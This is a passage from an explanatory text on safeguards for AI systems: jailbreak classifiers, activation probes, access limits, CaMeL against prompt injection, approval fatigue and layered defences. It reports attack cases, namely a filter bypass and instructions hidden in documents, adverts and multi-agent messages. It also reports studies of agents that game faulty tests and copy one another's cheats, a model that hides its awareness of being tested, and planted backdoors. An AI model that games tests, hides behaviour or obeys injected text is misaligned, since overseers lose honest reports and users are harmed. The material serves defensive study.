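The focus on universal jailbreaks reflects a threat model in which a non-expert needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which are wrong. If such a person had a 60% chance of a good answer at each of ten independent steps, all ten would be good only 0.6% of the time. Real steps are not independent or equally hard. Sharma and colleagues make a more detailed calculation of this kind and stress that it is only an illustration.

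The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's public website. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply, so harmful text still got out.

The team then trained a lighter pair of classifiers with a much longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds. These blocked 95% of the machine-made jailbreaks, compared with 14% with refusal training. They raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. Human attackers had not tested this version. The thousands of hours of red teaming were spent on the prototype, so the two results are evidence about different systems. According to Anthropic, a later bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak against this first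 generation of classifiers.

### False positives when harm is rare

Even an increase of 0.38 percentage points matters, because filters check everything and nearly all of it is harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones.

The filter stops 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful requests. It also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000 harmless requests. Anyone reviewing the blocked requests would read about a hundred harmless ones for each harmful one, and might well stop paying attention.

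The operator can move the threshold, at a price. These invented settings show a typical pattern:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful stopped, of 10 | Harmless blocked, of 999,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.01% | 8 | about 100 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | about 10,000 |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one stops 0.4 more harmful requests on average and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. That is more than 20,000 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. This may be worthwhile if a single miss could help someone cause an epidemic, but it would be absurd if only a $100 refund were at stake.

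The shop's own figures look much better, because one in 500 of its conversations involves an attempt at a wrongful refund. The middle setting would stop 1,900 of the 2,000 attempts and turn away about 1,000 honest customers, so most of the people it blocked would be attempting wrongful refunds. The remaining 100 attempts would cost $10,000, which is exactly the shop's limit. However, a filter that reads only messages is unlikely to catch 95% of attempts, because false claims look so much like true ones.

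Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by capping false positives on public collections of chatbot conversations, then catching as many attacks as they could within that cap. A commercial service has good reason to work in this order, since false positives can drive users away. But the cap limits how far the service can reduce the share of attacks it misses. A developer that has set a tolerable level of risk therefore has to check whether that share is low enough and, if not, find a better classifier or add another safeguard.

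Refusals increased more noticeably than average for questions about chemistry, so the burden of a weapons filter falls largely on students, teachers and chemists.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Staged checking makes better use of the same classifiers. A check that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything doubtful to one that uses more, as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* did with documents.

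Suppose the service's low-compute check flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Used alone, it would block 50,000 harmless requests in every million. Here, it instead sends flagged requests to the high-compute classifier, which blocks 2% of the harmless and 96% of the harmful requests it receives. Together, they block about 1,000 harmless requests and 9.5 harmful ones (99% of 96% is about 95%). This matches the single filter at its middle setting, but the high-compute classifier reads only a twentieth of the traffic.

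The lightweight check should therefore flag too many requests rather than too few, because a false alarm uses only a little extra computing, while a harmful request that it misses never reaches the better classifier. The shop could add a clerk as a last stage, so that an honest customer who was wrongly flagged would wait an hour instead of losing a refund.

Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers along these lines. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the existing design, which used one classifier for requests and another for replies. They found that an attacker could make the request and the reply each look innocent when read alone, so they replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request. In red teaming, this halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run.

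To reduce the computing power needed, they put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the computing power used by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier had to read everything, so it then accounted for about three-quarters of the remaining use. A first check that needed even less computing power would save most of that.

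### Probes that read internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open-weight model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

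Training a probe is difficult because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the reply while it is still being written. Many harmful replies start with several harmless sentences, and a naive training method would teach the probe to score those as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block.

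They tested the result on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose attacks hadn't gone into the training data. With the best probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

The finished system uses the probe as the first check on everything. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The team compared four designs:

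| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

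The clearest gain is in compute. Anthropic puts the whole system's overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The team ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. Per million exchanges, the probe would have passed on about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500.

Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless questions, but that figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025 on an older system. In the table's side-by-side comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less.

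The evidence on robustness is weaker than the decimal places in the table suggest. In this table, a serious weakness is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. The rates therefore count successful methods and do not directly measure the share of attacks that get through. The final system's rate is based on one such weakness, found in 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up three or four. The drop is encouraging, but luck could account for part of it.

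Participants in the red-teaming programme found no universal jailbreak against the final system. They had also found none against the design with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. Automated attacks have since become stronger. In its October 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported meeting its goal of building a method at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The number of hours people have spent attacking a filter is therefore a weaker measure of its strength than it was in 2025.

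Even a successful attack may leave the attacker with a less capable model than one without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions while using two attacks that disguise the conversation. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one could lower the score less.

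Probes can also detect a model's own tendencies. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task to get a good score. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The shop probably couldn't use its own probe, because a business that reaches a closed model over the internet normally sees only the model's text, not its activations.

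### Translating internal activity into text

A probe scores only the one thing its developer trained it to find. Some newer tools instead describe the activations in writing, which might reveal a problem nobody thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so the text has to carry the information. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool pointed to cases where the model was treating a conversation as a test without mentioning it in its replies. The researchers confirmed their case studies by other methods,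 which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read. This gives Anthropic a reason to want monitors based on translated activations to work. The company already runs such monitors on its live systems, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and researchers poorly understand their limits.

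For now, a developer can use the translations to find problems worth investigating and to add to other checks, but shouldn't release a system whose safety depends on them. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) doubts that better tools will change this, arguing that no safeguard based on reading a model in words can be completely sound, and that a system also needs fixed limits on what the model's output can affect.

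## Limits on who may use a system and what it may do

Filters and refusal training both rely on a model to judge text correctly. A developer can also limit who can use the system and what it is able to do, and these limits hold whatever the model concludes. They restrict who can exploit a mistake and how much harm the mistake can do, though they don't improve the model's judgement.

### Deciding who gets access

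The shop's agent discusses refunds only with customers who have signed in, and it can look up only the orders on that customer's account. Someone who guesses another customer's order number therefore can't use it to claim a refund. A dishonest customer can still make a false claim about a real order, but the shop knows which account made the claim and can close that account.

General-purpose models are harder to restrict because people with opposite aims can send the same request. A criminal may ask how to exploit a software flaw in the same words as an engineer who wants to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes one solution, which is to keep strict safeguards for the public and give verified users a version with fewer. For instance, a vaccine researcher might get a model that discusses pathogens more freely.

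OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for computer security. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. All approved users get existing models that refuse less security work. Users who go through further checks can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses even less and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI first released this variant to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

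OpenAI still blocks verified users from using its models to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. An attacker who takes over a verified account gets its privileges, and from June 1, 2026 OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security.

An identity check establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. Developers therefore tend to combine it with monitoring, which reduces users' privacy somewhat. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its permissive models where it can't see how people use them, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data.

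Staged release limits access at first and widens it in steps. A developer might start with a few partners under close monitoring, then admit verified businesses, then researchers and finally the public. This way, the developer can find problems while few people are able to exploit them. The shop could do the same by giving the agent to one customer in a hundred for the first month. Small trials tend to miss rare failures, though. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it.

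Most of these measures work because users reach the model through the developer's servers. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has no account to check or close. Staging helps only until the developer publishes the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still check the users of its own service, but its checks don't apply to anyone else with a copy.

### What an agent is able to do

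A system's permissions determine what a successful attack on it can achieve. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts.

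OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential thing it can finish before it needs a separate decision from someone or something else. With an unlimited refund tool, the shop agent's maximum completed effect is a full refund of the most expensive order in the database. A $50 cap reduces this to a $50 refund.

The shop therefore gives its agent read-only access to the order database and no way to change a customer's address. The refund tool sends money only to the card used for the order, and it holds any refund over $50 until a clerk approves it. The shop builds these checks into the tool rather than the agent's instructions, following OpenAI's advice to place a control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

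Read-only access is a sensible default, but it can still lead to harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The person can stop a bad reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted route, and a disclosure can't be undone.

A list of permitted tools also leaves a lot of room for abuse. An attacker who wants money doesn't need the agent to call a forbidden tool if it will call the payment tool with a different payee. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested how much each additional check helps, using banking tasks that included many unauthorised payments:

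| Checks in force | Unauthorised actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools only | 89% |
| Also where sensitive values, such as the payee, came from | 85% |
| Also whether the action fits the current stage of the task | 45% |
| Also how many times the agent may use the permission | 6% |

None of the settings blocked a legitimate action. Li and colleagues added the wrong-stage actions and repeated payments to the test themselves, so the size of each drop partly reflects their choice of cases. In a separate test with a different mix of attacks, removing the check on sensitive values raised the attack success rate from 5% to 24%. All the unauthorised actions that got past the full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's own request named the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, so the software could not detect that the user had been deceived.

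### Guarantees and probabilities

The refund tool's cap is a deterministic limit, which means the code makes the same decision every time for the same amount and approval status, however persuasive the customer was. If the code is correct and the agent has no other way to pay people, the shop can guarantee that no refund above $50 goes out without a clerk's approval. The guarantee doesn't cover whether a $40 refund was deserved, and it would fail if the agent could also issue store credit through a tool with no cap.

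A classifier is a probabilistic limit, which makes failures rarer but does not rule them out. If a classifier misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By contrast, a cap that blocks a $51 transaction blocks it on the hundredth attempt as well as the first.

Willison (2025) concludes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". That standard is reasonable where one success could expose a company's entire customer database, but it is too strict for small refunds. If the shop had a filter that really stopped 99% of the 2,000 attempts it expects each year, the remaining 20 would cost it about $2,000, well within its limit.

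Many safeguards combine the two kinds. The tool will always hold a $200 refund for approval, but the clerk reviewing it may still approve a false claim. The shop can guarantee only that a person had the chance to decide.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Because models can't reliably tell instructions from data, it makes sense to seek a guarantee against prompt injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, never shows untrusted data to the model that decides what to do.

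Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, attaches the courier's report and asks for a refund. Someone has hidden a line in the report telling the agent to refund a different order to a different card. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the report. It writes a short program that looks up the order, finds out from the report whether the lamp was damaged and, if so, refunds the order.
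2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the report, the interpreter passes the report to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as "damaged: yes".
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything derived from that value gets the same tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the shop's policies. One policy might be that the card number must come from the order database. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

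The hidden line can at most corrupt the answer about damage. It can't add a second refund, because the program was complete before either model received the report.

The tags fix a flaw in a design Willison proposed in 2023, which separated the two models. Debenedetti and colleagues considered a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make the second model return the attacker's address. The plan then runs as written but sends the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes, so the interpreter can stop and ask before sending.

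CaMeL addresses attacks by outsiders, but it treats the user's request as trustworthy, and the shop's users are its customers. If a customer lies about the lamp, CaMeL will still produce a secure plan for refunding it. The shop therefore needs other safeguards against most fraud.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and injections, with comparable task performance. Later researchers confirmed the security but found a much greater loss of performance. When Li and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 66.3% to 43.1%. The average task in a timed sample took 82 seconds instead of 6. In *SecureClaw*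 (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Both of these comparisons were made by researchers proposing a rival design, who had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set out to extend CaMeL, yet they found that it lowered the success rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They had to add descriptions of what every tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle results it never sees. The smaller loss with stronger models suggests that the loss will shrink as models improve, though 13 points is still large.

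Most of the failures occurred because the planner must commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that reads in the courier's report that the order came in two parcels can look up the second one. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner anticipated this. In several runs, a tool returned data for a different machine or date from the one requested, and the program continued despite the mismatch.

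Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen require even more planning in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branching program that covers what might appear on the screen. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

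Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can still misdirect an agent that takes only actions its planner approved in advance. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to a site the attacker controlled. Policies do little to prevent this because the same click could close a notice or delete a file.

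The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The fetching agent and the coordinator both handled an instruction hidden in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

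Their fix reduced the average attack success rate on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo to zero, from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 12.9% without either. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with neither defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show general immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested. But because of this result, the benchmark can no longer be used to measure how much CaMeL adds to a strong model. The reason to use CaMeL is its guarantee, which also covers injected instructions that nobody has thought of yet.

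### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much cheaper to apply, because it is a rule for designing agents and needs no special interpreter. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

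A damaging injection usually depends on three properties of the agent: an attacker's text can reach it, it has something worth stealing or misusing, and it has a way to act. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, giving it no private data, or having a person check each message before it goes out. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work without human approval or some other reliable check.

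An agent can sometimes switch between combinations of capabilities. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

The certainty the rule provides depends on how the developer removes a property. An assistant with no tool for sending email can't send any, but restricting an assistant to reading email from trusted senders is less secure, because an attacker may take over a friend's account. Meta claims only that the rule addresses the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or false statements, and a user may approve a harmful action without thinking.

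The refund agent has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and pays out money. The shop can't remove the first without turning customers away, and the agent would be little use without the second. The clerk's approval satisfies the rule for refunds above $50. The shop breaks the rule for refunds below that amount, and accepts the risk because each unapproved payment is small and goes back to the card that paid for the order. This argument would be weak for an agent with access to medical records, because no similar limit would keep the harm from each disclosure small.

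### How limits weaken in use

Permissions tend to widen as people under pressure take shortcuts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules that let some commands run without approval. That share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

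Permissions can also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. OpenAI warns that a software update may add write access to a connection that a company approved only for reading. It recommends reviewing such changes before agents can use them, and granting extra authority for a fixed time. If the shop raises its cap to $200 for the Christmas rush, the higher cap should automatically expire in January.

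People who are asked to approve an AI system's actions tend to stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

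Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the gap is too large for these factors to explain all of it. Approval fatigue, as the problem is usually called, doesn't make human approval useless, since the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for review. Plans come up less often than commands and give a person more to think about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

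Finally, permitted actions can still produce a forbidden result. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription it depends on is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay the supplier and the amount is within its limit, so it renews the subscription, committing the company to a contract that nobody authorised. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system permits email, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible-looking message. At the shop, a customer could collect six refunds of $45 on a $270 order without any single refund exceeding the cap.

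### Why the cap is $50

The cap has to be low enough to limit losses but high enough that the clerk has time to check the requests above it. Suppose the agent receives 50,000 refund requests a year, of which 30,000 are for more than $20, 10,000 for more than $50 and 4,000 for more than $100. The shop is open 250 days a year, and a clerk needs about eight minutes per request to check the courier's records and the customer's history.

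| Cap | Requests for the clerk each day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 120 | 16 hours |
| $50 | 40 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| $100 | 16 | about 2 hours |

If the agent could refund only up to $20 without approval, a single clerk would soon be approving requests unread. A $100 cap would leave the clerk with time to spare, but wrongful claims average $100, so the agent could pay many of them in full without review. With a $50 cap, one clerk can examine every request above the cap properly. The clerk sees the amount, the reason and the evidence together, because people tend to approve a bare refund request without thinking.

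To stop customers from splitting their claims, the tool adds up what it has paid each customer without approval in the past 30 days, so if someone claims six refunds of $45, the second goes to the clerk. The cap alone doesn't keep the shop within its yearly limit, since 2,000 wrongful refunds of $50 would cost $100,000. It also doesn't guarantee the $500 limit on a single loss, because the clerk might approve a false claim for $800. A fraudster with twenty accounts could take $1,000 a month in unapproved refunds, so the shop has to make extra accounts hard to open, for example by allowing only one for each payment card.

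## How much protection several layers give together

The $50 cap limits what each wrongful refund can cost without a clerk's approval, so the shop's yearly loss now depends mainly on how many of the 2,000 expected attempts succeed. Suppose the shop has trained its agent to turn down doubtful claims, but the agent still accepts 20% of the wrongful ones. The shop adds a checker, a separate language model that reads the conversation and can block a refund before the tool pays it. On its own, the checker misses 10% of wrongful claims. Without the cap, at $100 a claim, the shop would lose $40,000 a year with only the trained agent and $20,000 with only the checker. Both losses exceed its $10,000 limit.

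### The product rule

With both layers in place, a wrongful refund goes out only if both miss it. The agent accepts 400 of the 2,000 attempts. If the checker misses 10% of those 400, then 40 refunds go out, which is 2% of all attempts, and the shop loses $4,000. For any number of layers, the calculation is:

joint miss rate = first layer's miss rate × second layer's miss rate × third layer's miss rate, and so on

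This product rule makes layering look very effective. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If a disaster requires all ten to fail at once, the chance of it is one in ten billion by this rule.

But the rule works only if the layers fail independently, which means that a claim that has fooled one layer is no more likely than any other claim to fool the next. The shop measured the checker's 10% on wrongful claims in general. The 400 claims that matter are the ones that have already fooled a language model, and they may well be harder. What holds in every case is a slightly different rule:

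joint miss rate = agent's miss rate × checker's miss rate on the claims the agent accepted

The shop doesn't know that last figure, and the two overall miss rates only narrow the share of attempts that will pass to between 0% and 10%. None pass if the two layers never miss the same claim, and 10% pass if the agent accepts everything the checker misses. The yearly loss could therefore be between $0 and $20,000.

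### What a shared failure does to the sum

Suppose 5% of fraud attempts include a convincing fake photo of a broken lamp, which both models always accept as proof, so these attempts get past both layers. On all other attempts the layers fail independently, and their miss rates across all attempts are still 20% and 10%.

The 5% of attempts that defeat both the agent and the checker account for 5 percentage points of the agent's 20% miss rate. The other 15 points come from the remaining 95% of attempts, so the agent misses 15/95 of those, or 15.8%. By the same reasoning, the checker misses 5/95 of them, or 5.3%. Attempts in this group that both miss make up 95% × 15.8% × 5.3% = 0.8% of all attempts. Adding the 5% that defeat both gives 5.8%, which is 116 refunds totalling $11,600.

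The loss has almost tripled and is now above the shop's limit, although neither layer's overall miss rate has risen. The loss grew because the checker now misses 29% of the claims the agent accepts (116 of 400). The shop would find this out only by testing the checker on those claims.

A fake photo has no effect on a rule about amounts, so the cap reduces the loss to at most $5,800, not counting any larger claims that the clerk wrongly approves.

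Safety engineers have a standard way to allow for shared failures, called the beta factor model. They divide each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause that disables all the components together. Beta (β) is the fraction with a common cause. For two identical components that each fail with probability m:

probability that both fail = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

If two identical checkers each miss 10% of attempts and β is 10%, the shared part is 1% and the independent part is 9% × 9%, or 0.8%. So 1.8% of attempts pass both checkers, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent. A third identical checker would lower this to about 1.1%, but no number of checkers could bring it below 1%, because extra layers reduce only the independent part. In Dung and Mai's example of ten safeguards, a β of 1% would raise the chance that all of them fail from one in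 ten billion to one in a thousand.

The shop's calculation uses the same reasoning, but its layers have different miss rates. Shared failures make up a quarter of the agent's misses and half of the checker's.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from past breakdowns. Estimating it is harder for an AI developer because attackers choose their inputs. Once the fake photo works, the people who used it will use it again and may tell others. If the photo's share of attempts rose from 5% to 10%, at least 200 refunds would go out, even if the layers stopped everything else.

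### Layers that do different jobs

The product rule also assumes that each layer could have stopped the harm by itself. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider a care-home robot for which this is untrue. One layer checks that the robot's plan matches its instructions and the home's policies, a second checks that conditions in the building allow the plan, and a third keeps the robot's movements safe. If the third layer fails, the robot can knock someone over even though its plan was sound.

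Such a robot is safe only when all three layers work. If each works 99% of the time, Bensalem and colleagues' most cautious formula guarantees only that all three work at least 97% of the time, because the three 1% failure rates may add up. The robot is safer when failures overlap, and if the three layers always failed on the same occasions, it would be safe 99% of the time.

A list of safeguards can therefore suggest more protection than it provides. If the shop has one measure against instructions hidden in attachments and another against lying customers, it has only one layer against each. Before multiplying failure rates, the shop has to go through its threat model and count, for each route to harm, only the layers that could interrupt it.

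### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques that aim to make an AI system behave well in the first place. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, and some use a version in which another model rates the outputs against written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering, including circuit breaking, finds and alters the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker models can do, and the developer uses the results to train a stronger model.

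They then asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often because it makes the model less capable.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be well behaved.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
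- **Spillover:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Judging:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training and applies them in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
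|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
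| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

"Fails" here means a non-negligible chance of failure. The three techniques at the top are the easiest to add to existing training, but they share five weaknesses, any of which could make all three fail in a developer's system that used them together. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both. However, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model that had been through debate training.

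The table records two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and it doesn't entirely match their discussion. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness and still fail on different cases, so β can't be calculated from the table, which is more useful as a guide to where weaknesses are likely to overlap. The concern has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model and found that three standard kinds of safety training together could fail to remove it.

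### Failures that spread from one agent to another

In the photo example, both layers fail because of the same outside cause. One failure can also cause the next, particularly when several AI agents work together and read each other's output.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by writing code designed to fool it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

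When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. If agents in teams of four cheated independently at that rate, all four members would cheat in about one team in 40,000. Vaid put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

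Vaid also found a more familiar kind of common cause, a sentence in the team agents' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of these agents cheated. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Because the team agents had all received the same sentence, a developer could not have counted them as independent checks on one another.

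Agents can copy each other's cheats even when a reviewer rejects almost all of them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and they learn a method that works from any cheat in the record. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

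Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. In teams, a warning helped much less once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated.

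These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that one company's models won't copy cheats.

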